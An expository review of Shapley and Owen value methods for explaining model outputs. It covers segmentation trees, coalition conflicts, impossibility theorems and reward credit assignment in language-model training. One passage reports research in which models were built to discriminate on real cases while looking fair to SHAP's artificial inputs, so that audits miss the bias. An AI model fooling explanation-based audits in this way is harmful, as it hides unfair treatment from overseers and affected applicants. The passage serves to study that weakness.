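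They claim that two common ways of segmenting images violate this property: SHAP's rectangles, and SLIC, which groups nearby pixels of similar colour. Their proof for rectangles is that a larger rectangle may add background clutter, which could hide the dog from the model. This shows that a violation is possible, but the argument isn't specific to rectangles, since a larger segment of any shape could add clutter. They offer no proof for SLIC.

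Whether the property can hold depends on the model and the image as well as the tree. Every tree has the whole image at the top, so if a model recognises a dog in one segment but labels the whole image as a sofa and not a dog, every tree that contains that segment violates the property.

O-Shap builds its own tree. An edge detector first divides the image into small segments. The method then merges adjacent segments with close scores, measured by $|f(G_i) - f(G_j)|$, until only the whole image is left. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that such a tree has the T-property, but it assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, which need not be true for a neural network. For example, a classifier for photographs of a single coin could accept either of two coins alone but reject both together. If the coins were adjacent segments, O-Shap would merge them early because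 their scores match, and the resulting tree would violate the T-property. The proof also requires every merge to join segments with similar scores, which isn't guaranteed when merging continues up to the whole image.

The main experiment tested explanations of a ResNet50 on ImageNet-S50. The scores below compare O-Shap with its two closest rivals. Higher scores are better. h-SHAP is an earlier hierarchical method that splits images into rectangles.

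| Measure | O-Shap | SHAP | h-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution falling on the target (EBPG) | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 |
| Overlap with the object's outline (mIoU) | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
| Match with the bounding box | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |
| F1 | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.411 |
| AUC | 0.587 | 0.559 | 0.573 |

Four other methods, including two based on gradients, scored below O-Shap on all five measures. O-Shap had a clear lead on overlap with the outline but did much worse than SHAP on the bounding box. The other differences were small and reported without margins of error. O-Shap took 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 3.7 for SHAP and 0.5 for h-SHAP.

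These numbers don't test the claim about segmentation. A test would require running the Owen value on the same images with rectangles, with SLIC and with O-Shap's tree. Zhou and colleagues compared these three, but they report the results only as heatmaps for six images. O-Shap's heatmaps look tidier, which is weak evidence that the other segmentations are flawed.

The paper also tests O-Shap on census records with 14 features. O-Shap's attributions were correlated with one another in much the same pattern as the features themselves, while SHAP's were not. The paper counts this in O-Shap's favour. But a model may use only one of two correlated features, and accurate attributions for the two should then differ.

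O-Shap's merging rule uses the model only to score each segment alone. In the credit example, I, P and R all score 0 alone, so every pair would be equally similar under the rule. It would therefore provide no basis for choosing the partition that gives 6, 3, 3 over the one that gives 9, 3, 0. Finding out which features work together requires testing them in combination.

### Conflicts between a group and its members

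*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) uses such combinations to judge whether a proposed group is a natural unit for the model. It starts from cases where a group's attribution as a single player differs from the sum of its members' attributions as separate players, which it calls a conflict of attributions. For example, Location gets 6 points as one player, but the Shapley values of its members, P and R, add up to 4.

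To explain such conflicts, they split the model's output into interactions. An AND interaction adds its effect only if all of its inputs are present, like the unanimity games used to prove Owen's theorem. An OR interaction adds its effect if at least one of its inputs is present. Write $I(T)$ for the total effect of the interactions among exactly the inputs in $T$. The Shapley value divides each effect equally among the inputs involved, so $\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} I(T)/|T|$. For a group $S$, Zheng and colleagues count only the interactions that contain the whole group:

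$$\psi(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\, I(T).$$

The members' Shapley values then add up to $\psi(S)$ plus a remainder, which is the conflict:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - \psi(S) = \sum_{\substack{T \cap S \neq \varnothing \\ T \not\supseteq S}} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\, I(T).$$

So the conflict comes from interactions that include some but not all members of the group. If a language model treats "raining cats and dogs" purely as an idiom, no interaction involves "cats" without the other three words, so there is no conflict.

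This explanation applies to their own measure $\psi$, which is not the group's share under the Owen value. The credit game splits into AND interactions worth 12 for {I, P}, 12 for {I, R} and −12 for {I, P, R}. Only the last contains both location features, so $\psi(\{P,R\}) = \tfrac23 \cdot (-12) = -8$, although location never lowers anyone's score. The other two interactions add 12 points for location, bringing its total to 4.

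The gap between 4 and the Owen total of 6 arises instead because the Shapley and Owen values divide the interaction among all three features differently. In general, the two rules can give a group different totals only if some interaction includes at least two members of one group and at least one member of another.

The same game can also be split into OR interactions, worth 12 for income alone, 12 for {P, R} and −12 for {I, P, R}. Now $\psi(\{P,R\}) = 12 - 8 = 4$, and the conflict disappears. Zheng and colleagues choose the split whose effects have the smallest sum of absolute values. That sum is 36 points for both splits here, and no mixture of AND and OR interactions has a smaller one, so both splits satisfy their criterion equally well.

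The choice matters for their test of whether a group is natural. One of their measures, $Q(S)$, takes all the interactions that involve the group and calculates what share of their strength comes from those containing the whole group. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value is supposed to identify a good group. In the credit example it gives:

| Proposed group | AND interactions | OR interactions |
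|---|---|---|
| {P, R} | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| {I, P} | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The AND split favours grouping income with the postcode, and the OR split favours grouping the two location features. Analysts often want to group redundant features, which tend to fit an OR description.

Zheng and colleagues had better results on functions with a known structure. They trained networks on 20 sums of products, where each sum is a set of AND interactions. $Q$ averaged 0.95 for groups that the interactions always contained whole, and 0.01 for groups that they contained only in part. In a sentiment test with the language model BERT-large, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.74, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the name "blair witch" in half, scored 0.43. The calculation needs the worth of every combination of inputs, so they limited each sentence to ten words and explained only ten stones at a time when they applied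 the method to a program that plays Go.

### Deriving the groups from the model

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use interactions to create the groups in the first place. Measure worth as the change from the baseline. Two sets of features $A$ and $B$ interact if, for some cases,

$$v(A \cup B) - v(B) \neq v(A),$$

so that $A$ contributes a different amount when $B$ is present. Their method puts interacting features in the same group until the model's output is a plain sum of one term per group. Each group's attribution is then its worth alone, $v(G_k)$. This equals its Shapley value in the game between groups, because the group contributes the same amount in every order.

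For example, in the model $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, each feature has a Shapley value of 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to $X_1$ and 2 to the group $\{X_2, X_3\}$. Sivill and Flach prefer this because setting either $X_2$ or $X_3$ back to zero lowers the output by 2, twice as much as doing the same to $X_1$. With conditional draws, Shapley Sets can also group features that depend on each other in the data, even if the model uses only one of them.

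Testing every possible grouping would take far too long, so the algorithm starts by testing one feature against all the others at once. If it finds an interaction, it splits the others in half and tests each half, and so on down to single features. It then groups the feature with those it interacts with and tests that group against the remaining features. The running time grows as $n \log n$ for $n$ features, whereas computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating $2^n$ coalitions.

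In the credit example, income interacts with both location features, so by definition all three belong in one group with an attribution of 12. This attribution is correct, but an analyst can't tell from it how much location mattered. Using the Owen value to divide the 12 points would give 8, 2 and 2, the same as with no groups.

The algorithm can also miss an interaction if it checks too few cases. Suppose it compares only this applicant with the baseline applicant and starts with the postcode. The postcode adds 0 points alone and 0 points to I and R together, so the algorithm detects no interaction and puts the postcode in its own group. I and R then form a group worth 12 points. If it starts with R instead, {I, P} gets 12 points and R gets 0. If it starts with I, all three features end up in one group.

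Sivill and Flach draw cases at random from the data, which makes such misses less likely but doesn't rule them out. They also ignore interactions smaller than a threshold, because almost every input in a large neural network may interact slightly with every other, and all the inputs could then end up in a single group. The analyst chooses the threshold, so the groups again depend partly on the analyst's choice.

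## Whether a fair division is a faithful explanation

Once an analyst has chosen the groups, the Owen axioms allow only one division of the output. Researchers often go further and treat this division as an explanation of what the model did. Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain a model's output is to divide it among the inputs.
2. The game represents the model.
3. The axioms suit models as well as they suit people who share proceeds.
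4. Only one rule satisfies the axioms.
5. Therefore, the division this rule gives explains the output.

The uniqueness proof supports only the fourth premise, and critics have attacked all four.

### Shares hide how the inputs combine

With the location features in one group, the Owen values for the lender's model are 6 points for income (I), 3 for the postcode (P) and 3 for the neighbourhood's average income (R). A different model that adds 6 points for high income, 3 for a favourable postcode and 3 for a favourable R, each regardless of the others, has the same Owen values. But if only the postcode entry were changed to an unfavourable one, the applicant would lose 3 points under this second model and none under the lender's, because the favourable R would be enough to keep all 12.

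*The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) separates main effects from interaction effects, which the shares combine. An input's main effect is the change in output when that input alone moves from its baseline value to the applicant's. Interaction effects make up the rest of the total change. In the additive model the main effects are 6, 3 and 3, with no interactions. In the lender's model every main effect is 0, so all 12 points come from interactions. A list of all the effects would be complete, but $n$ inputs have $2^n - 1$ of them, which is over a million for 20 inputs. A defender of the first premise can fairly reply that any readable summary has to leave something out.

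The summary may leave out what the reader wanted, though. Kumar and colleagues draw on research into how people explain things to each other, which finds that people select a few causes instead of dividing credit among all of them. In one example from that research, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that temperature is the better explanation, because neither mutation was necessary. This case has the same structure as the credit example, with temperature in place of income. Out of a total of 12, the Shapley value gives temperature 8 and each mutation 2. Grouping the mutations changes this to 6, 3 and 3, which is even further from Lipton's answer. But having at least one mutation was also necessary, so the equal totals of 6 for temperature and the group reflect what was necessary better than the individual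 shares do.

Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies its inputs, where the inputs are independent and average zero. If any input is unknown, the expected output is zero, so all the inputs get equal Shapley values, whatever their sizes. When the inputs are 10, 1 and 1, each gets a third of the output, which is 10. Grouping the last two changes the split to 5, 2.5 and 2.5, but only because the total is now divided equally between two groups, and an input's size still has no effect on its share.

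### One model gives many games

Before choosing a mask, the analyst has to choose which output to divide. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds and its final decision. They found that the most important feature, and even the sign of an attribution, can differ among the three. For example, suppose a baseline applicant has log-odds of −5, high income adds 4, a good postcode adds 2, and the lender approves anyone above 0. These are the shares for an applicant with both:

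| Output to divide | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 4 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Decision (1 = approve) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Income counts for twice as much as the postcode in the log-odds, but the two count equally in the decision because neither is enough for approval on its own. Grouping the inputs cannot change these numbers, since there are only two inputs.

A harder problem is that masking with conditional draws can credit an input that the model ignores, as in the earlier example of $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$. Sundararajan and Najmi give a more extreme case, in which the model takes inputs $x$ and $y$ but returns $y^2$. Almost all the data are split equally between $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, where the first number is $x$, and a tiny fraction are $(5,5)$. Either input alone identifies the case $(5,5)$, so the two inputs equally share the difference between its output of 25 and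 the average of about 2.5, as happened with the applicant whose every value was unique. Each input gets about 11.25, although $x$ has no effect. They warn that in a fairness analysis, this could make a model seem to use a feature that its developers had excluded.

They also claim that additivity fails here, but the failure depends on changing the set of players between games. The credit for $y$ is 22.5 in a model of $y$ alone, 0 in a model that returns only $x$, and 13.25 in the model $y^2 + x$. If both inputs are players in all three games, $y$ gets 11.25, 2 and 13.25, and the first two sum to the third.

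Janzing and colleagues defend independent draws with a causal argument. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Income and postcode may influence each other in the world, but typing a new postcode into the program doesn't change the income entry. The entries cause the program's output. Fixing some of them and letting the rest vary as they do in the data gives exactly the same average as independent draws. The analyst doesn't need to know anything about causes in the outside world.

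The opposing view is that investigators sometimes want to find indirect influence. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, where a lender uses location as a stand-in for a characteristic it is not allowed to consider. Conditional draws can credit that characteristic even if the model never receives it directly. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) tries to reconcile the two views by using causal knowledge to separate an input's direct effect from its indirect effect through other inputs.

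Independent draws can also create unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which $x_3$ is always the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Masking $x_3$ alone almost always produces a combination absent from the training data, so the attribution depends on model behaviour that may be irrelevant to real cases. They report that Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminate on real applicants but produce fair outputs on the artificial cases SHAP creates, so that the explanations appeared to show no discrimination.

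Researchers disagree about conditional draws. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls them standard, while Janzing and colleagues call them conceptually wrong. Janzing's argument seems stronger for someone asking what the program does with its entries, because conditional draws can't distinguish an entry the program uses from one that is merely correlated with it.

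A different kind of mask might avoid the choice. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) considers the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with correlated inputs that average zero. For the case $(2,0)$ and a correlation of 0.8, conditional draws give $x_1$ credit of 4 and $x_2$ credit of −2.8. The second input gets a large negative share for being average, because $x_2$ is normally high when $x_1 = 2$. The paper's preferred definition of worth, which uses a different projection, gives 2 and 0. These numbers match the formula more closely, but a fixed baseline of zeros gives the same result, so the example is weak evidence for the newer method.

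### Axioms about games and axioms about models

The Shapley and Owen axioms describe the worths of coalitions, which can have different properties from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model $x_1 + x_2$, where the inputs are independent and each is 1 or 2. The first equals 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. At $(2,2)$, their shares are $1-p$ and $1-q$. The model treats both inputs alike and they have the same value here, so Sundararajan and Najmi count unequal shares as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value did more to move the output away from its average. This seems right, because the attribution divides the output's difference from its average rather than the output itself. But it means an analyst can't promise inputs equal credit just because the model treats them alike.

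Additivity has drawn objections even when the game is not in dispute. Kumar and colleagues point out that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They also show that without additivity, a rule could give null players nothing and split the total equally among everyone else. In a linear model, that rule would give inputs with large and small coefficients the same credit. Avoiding this requires additivity or something like it. Marginality, which can replace additivity for both the Shapley and Owen values, also rules out the equal split, so the objection to adding games doesn't defeat either value.

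Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that efficiency is the only axiom that matters for explanation. They describe two large families of efficient rules. The Weber set contains every rule that averages marginal contributions over orders of arrival, with any probabilities assigned to the orders. The Harsanyi set contains every rule that divides each Harsanyi dividend among the members of its coalition in fixed proportions, whatever those proportions are. The Owen value belongs to both because it gives the admissible orders equal probability and divides each dividend equally among groups, then equally within them.

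All the rules in these families also satisfy the null player and additivity axioms. A null player contributes nothing in any order and belongs to no coalition with a nonzero dividend. What an analyst gives up by choosing freely from the two families is symmetry, which may be worth giving up when one feature causes another. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to use only the orders in which causes arrive before their effects. The lender looks R up from the postcode, so P must come before R:

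| Orders allowed | I | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| P and R together | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| P before R | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| P before R, and together | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the remaining orders count equally, a redundant effect such as R can then still change the other features' shares, although Kumar and colleagues state that it doesn't. Income gets 8 points in the third row, compared with 6 at the competitor that doesn't record R. The shares match the competitor's only in the last row, which also requires P and R to arrive together. Causal order determines which of the two location features gets the credit, and grouping stops the extra column from changing income's share.

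The choice among these four rows depends on facts about lending and on what the reader wants to know. The axioms only describe what follows from each choice.

### Several unique answers

Even with the game fixed, the Shapley value's uniqueness depends on the exact list of axioms. Lundberg and Lee claimed that local accuracy, missingness and consistency were enough to single it out. In Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample, the model multiplies three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and all three equal 1 in the case being explained. The value 1 is so rare that the expected output is practically 0 until all three inputs are known. A rule that always adds the inputs in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ therefore gives all the credit to $x_3$. This rule has all three properties, but the Shapley value gives each input a third of the credit. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025)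 adds a form of symmetry to the list and proves uniqueness for a given model, case and way of representing absent inputs in the model's input.

Sundararajan and Najmi also tried to fix the problem by stating axioms for the model itself. They prove that, given a baseline, the Shapley value with fixed-baseline masking is the only method with certain properties, including demand monotonicity, which requires that if a model's output never decreases as an input rises, raising that input never lowers its credit. But integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case, is the only method that satisfies another list, which has proportionality in place of demand monotonicity. Proportionality requires that if the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, credit is proportional to the inputs' values.

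For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and case $(5,1)$, the fixed-baseline Shapley value and integrated gradients divide the same total of 216 differently. The Shapley value gives 170 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$, while integrated gradients gives them 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Each division is the only one that satisfies its method's axioms, so uniqueness is not a reason to prefer either.

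The Owen value also requires someone to choose a partition first. But a partition can enter a calculation without anyone stating it. Sundararajan and Najmi examine Deep SHAP, a faster method that assigns credit one network layer at a time. If a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$ by first multiplying $x_1$ and $x_2$, Deep SHAP gives these two a quarter of the credit each and $x_3$ a half. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets the half. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as a violation of symmetry. The credits are exactly the Owen values when the two inputs multiplied first form a group and the third is on its own. An analyst who uses Owen values has to state the group and can give a reason for it, while Deep SHAP takes it from the order of multiplication, which has no effect on the output.

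### Credit for irrelevant inputs

Another line of criticism compares attributions with logical explanations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) looks for sets of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, but would no longer do so if any input were removed from the set. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. The paper proves that for yes-or-no models with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can get a Shapley value that makes it look more important than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant input can get a value of 0 while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value.

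A model with numerical scores and only two inputs is enough to show how this happens. All four combinations are equally common, and the model gives these scores:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the case $(1,1)$, the score is 1. Because $x_1 = 1$ guarantees this score, $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. The average score is 1.5. Learning $x_1$ first lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1, while learning it after $x_2$ raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. The two contributions cancel, so $x_1$ gets 0. Learning $x_2$ first lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 0.5, and learning it second changes nothing, so $x_2$ gets an average of −0.5. With only two inputs, the Owen values are the same under every partition.

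The Shapley value does explain why the score was 1 instead of the average 1.5, and $x_2$ did affect that comparison whenever $x_1$ was unknown. But although the null player axiom guarantees that an unused input gets 0 under suitable masking, an input that gets 0 may still have determined the output. Anyone who reads 0 as "the model ignored this" will therefore be wrong about $x_1$.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes a different measure of importance that respects relevance. Another way to correct the scores is to keep Shapley's or Owen's rule and change the game, so that a coalition is worth 1 if its members' values guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant input is then always a null player. If a coalition with this input guarantees the output, it contains an irreducible set without the input, so the coalition would still guarantee the output if the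 input were removed. In the example, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. In the credit example, the new game divides every coalition's worth by 12, so the Owen value still gives half of the credit to income and a quarter each to P and R.

The new game no longer records how far an input moved the score or in which direction. Checking that a set of values guarantees an output is also much harder than averaging over samples, especially for a large neural network. The counterexamples are best read as an objection to a particular game, and they affect the Owen value as much as the Shapley value when the analyst uses that game.

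### An impossibility theorem

Many people read an attribution as a guide to what would change the output. Kumar and colleagues show how this can mislead them, using a model with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and a person with $x = 1$ gets 2, so $x$ gets an attribution of 2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the score, but the score is already at its maximum.

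Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this mismatch into a general result about any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline cases, which is efficiency. A method is linear if it satisfies a weak form of additivity: when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get in a model consisting only of its own function.

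Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes as one input moves slightly away from its current value. The user has two possibilities in mind, for example that the output rises or that it falls, and has to choose between them from the attributions alone. Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably the user recognises each possibility, in the worst case over all the models that fit it. The theorem states that

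$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attributions can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that some baseline cases lie outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones that follow a chosen pattern near the current value and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

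Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. An applicant with an income of 50 (in thousands) gets 12 points, and the baseline applicant, with an income of 20, gets 0. By completeness, the attribution for income must be 12. In one model the score might keep rising above 50, and in another it might peak just below 50 and then fall. Both models give an attribution of 12, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a small raise would help. A third model could match the first everywhere between 45 and 55 but also award 12 points at 20, and its attribution would be 0. The example extends to models with many inputs, because a model can ignore all but one of them, and linearity then reduces the problem to the one-input case.

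The theorem doesn't cover every attribution method, so Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly when they say it shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The gradient, which is the model's slope at the current case, is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examine how often attributions fail outside the worst case. They consider a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn at random. Under stated conditions, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from that of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested 20 cases per network. The task was either to determine whether raising a feature would increase the output or to find the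 features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

The best reply is that an attribution can correctly answer the question the user is asking. In the income example, 12 correctly explains why the applicant scored 12 instead of 0, and the theorem does not contradict this. But the reply helps only if readers know which comparison the attribution makes. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP measures and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a medical study that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that dropping a clinical trial's eligibility criteria would not affect its measured outcome.

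### Owen values under the theorem

With a fixed baseline or independent draws, the Owen value is complete because it is efficient. It is also linear because, for models without interactions, it equals the Shapley value, which is linear. The theorem therefore applies to Owen values under every partition and to Winter values. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend their result to questions about groups of features, so reporting only group totals does not avoid it.

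With conditional draws, the method is not linear in the theorem's sense. In the earlier example of the model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, $x_1$ gets credit of 1/4, but it would get 1/2 if it were the model's only input. The same construction still works, however. If a model depends only on $x_j$, its conditional Owen value is $f(x_j)$ minus a weighted average of $f$ over possible values of $x_j$. That average includes the case where nothing else is known, so it covers values far from the current one. Changing the model at those distant values can produce any attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the current value.

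Bilodeau and colleagues' image experiments probably already tested grouped attributions. The images had too many pixels for an ordinary Shapley calculation, so they used the SHAP library's image option, which masks groups of pixels together. If this was the library's usual PartitionExplainer, the results were Winter values from a tree that stopped early. These attributions were no better than guessing for answering questions about single pixels. Questions about whole regions would have tested grouping more fairly.

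For questions about small changes, it is better to make the changes and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many runs this takes if the model's output can't change faster than a known rate. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when one feature moves by up to 0.05. Five random trials find such a change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. They estimate that testing ten features at once would take about 20,000 trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so direct testing works best when the user has a few specific features in mind.

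### Dependent inputs, where grouping helps

These results about small changes don't depend on the inputs being related, but other failures do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry overlapping information. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can rank such features differently. Suppose a lender trains two models that predict equally well, one using the postcode and the other using R. Rankings faithful to each model would put different features first, so a stable ranking, one that stays the same for both models, must be wrong about one of them. The lender can avoid this by reporting only the total for location, which leaves the postcode and R unranked against each other.

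Grouping also limits the deception that Slack and colleagues demonstrated, in which a model behaves differently on impossible cases. If the groups are statistically independent, any combination of whole groups could occur in a real case, so such a model cannot distort the group totals. It can still distort the split within a group, where masking separates features that belong together. If the groups are related, as income and location usually are, it can also distort the group totals to some extent.

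A feature that the model doesn't use can still get credit if it is correlated with one that the model does use. In an example from Il Idrissi and colleagues, the model is $X_1 + X_2$, and a third feature, $X_3$, has correlation $\rho$ with $X_1$ but no role in the model. The variance of the output is divided among the features, and a coalition's worth is the share of the variance that its members can predict. The Shapley value of $X_3$ is $\rho^2/4$, or 0.16 when the correlation is 0.8. Grouping $X_1$ with $X_3$ doesn't change this, because $X_2$ is independent of both and contributes the same amount in every order. The Owen values for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are therefore the same as the Shapley values: 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16. For this case, Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend proportional marginal effects, a different rule that gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

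## Crediting parts of a text in language models

To apply the Owen value to a text, someone first has to choose the players, the groups and the worth. A text has no ready-made list of inputs like the entries on a loan form, so the players can be tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes), phrases, sentences or whole documents in the prompt. The groups can follow grammar, adjacency or meaning. The worth can be the probability of a particular output, a score from another model, or success at a task such as finding a product.

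Suppose a shopper types "waterproof hiking boots with Gore-Tex lining" and the search results score 0.6. Any part of the query also scores 0.6 if it includes the boots and at least one of the two waterproofing terms, and 0 otherwise. With the three phrases as players, this is the credit example again, with the boots in place of income. The Shapley values are 0.4 for the boots and 0.1 for each waterproofing term. Grouping the two waterproofing terms by meaning gives Owen values of 0.3 for the boots and 0.15 for each term. Grouping by grammar instead puts "waterproof" with "hiking boots", since they are in the same noun phrase, and gives 0.45 for the boots, 0.15 for "waterproof" and 0 for the lining. Grammatical groups are easy to produce with a parser, but they often miss redundancy because phrases that repeat the same information can be far apart in a sentence.

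An explanation of a finished answer usually credits the parts of the prompt that led to it. The model stays the same, though a mistake in the credits misleads the reader. In training, the players are parts of the model's own output, and their credits change what it writes later, so mistakes in those credits affect the model itself.

### Explaining a finished answer

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces one word of an answer, such as a date or a name, back to the text supplied in the prompt. The players are the individual tokens of that text, without any groups. For each token, the method stores a numerical representation of the words just before it. To explain a word in the answer, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding words most resemble those before the answer word. These tokens vote on the word, with closer matches counting for more. A coalition is worth 1 if the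 vote favours the word in the answer and 0 otherwise. The structure of this game makes it possible to calculate exact Shapley values in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens.

The method located the supporting text 11–23% more accurately than earlier methods on two benchmarks. But adding a token can raise the worth only if the token is identical to the word in the answer, so a source containing "3" gets no positive credit for the answer "three". The vote also comes from a lookup table, so the method can find a matching passage even if the language model got the fact from its training. This is good enough for a reader who wants evidence to check. Testing whether the model used the passage would require removing it from the prompt and measuring how the model's own probability for the answer changes.

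### One reward for a whole response

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The reward model gives each complete response a single score, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to write responses that score higher.

The language model may generate hundreds of tokens before it receives this score. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) calls such a reward sparse. An otherwise good summary with one false sentence might get a middling score that doesn't identify the sentence to change.

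Training can still work, because helpful tokens appear more often in high-scoring responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, relies on this. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage,

$$\hat A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r$ is the response's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the sample. Every token in the response gets this same advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The false sentence in a good summary is therefore reinforced along with the rest, until enough other samples correct the mistake. Crediting each part separately should make learning faster.

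### SCAR

In *SCAR* (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards), Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the reward model's score for a response among its parts. The players are tokens in very short responses, grammatical phrases in medium ones and sentences in long ones. *SCAR* computes a coalition's worth by replacing the absent parts with blank spaces and scoring the result with the reward model. The empty coalition is worth 0 by definition.

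The language model receives each part's credit as a reward when it finishes writing that part. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls how much of the score they distribute this way, and the rest still arrives at the end:

$$R_t = R_t^{\text{KL}} + \alpha R_t^{\text{credit}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,r.$$

Here $t$ is a token's position, $T$ is the last token's position, and $R_t^{\text{KL}}$ is the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. They set $\alpha$ to 1 for summaries and 0.8 for their other two tasks.

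In one example, the model continues a film review that begins "While some scenes were". The phrase "disturbing to sit through" gets a total credit of −3.2, while "powerful" gets 2.2 and "moving" gets 4.0. An earlier method, Attention-Based Credit (ABC), divides the score in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. Attention weights are never negative, so ABC cannot penalise the phrase.

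Cao and colleagues arrange the parts in a tree with a simple parser and use the SHAP library to compute Owen values, to limit the number of scores they need from the reward model. Because the groups are nested, the results are Winter values. Cao and colleagues call them an approximation of the Shapley value, but Winter values divide the credit differently.

They also prove that distributing the reward does not change the optimal policy, meaning the best rule for choosing the next token. By efficiency, the credits add up to $r$, so a response earns $\alpha r + (1-\alpha) r = r$ in total, and each policy keeps its expected total reward. Because the proof needs only efficiency, it would also hold if every token got an equal share or the first token got everything. It therefore does not show that Owen credit is better than other ways of dividing the reward.

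This proof also does not fully match how training works. Cao and colleagues use the PPO algorithm, which evaluates a token by the rewards that arrive from that token onwards. This is normally safe, because a later token cannot change a reward already received. But SCAR calculates its credits from the finished response, so the credit for an early token depends on what comes after it.

Suppose the model has written "not" and must choose between "boring" and "great". The reward model gives "not boring" a score of 1 and "not great" a score of −1. Alone, "boring" scores −1, "great" scores 1 and "not" scores 0. In "not boring", the word "not" adds 0 if it is added first and 2 if it is added after "boring", so it gets the average, 1, and "boring" gets 0. In "not great", "not" gets −1 and "great" gets 0. The second word gets 0 whichever one the model chooses, so with $\alpha = 1$, PPO has no reward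 at that point that favours the better choice. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the model still receives a fifth of the phrase's score at the end, which favours "boring".

SCAR nevertheless did better than the alternatives in the experiments. Cao and colleagues report these average rewards over five runs:

| Task | Model | Single final reward | Equal share per token | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
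| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

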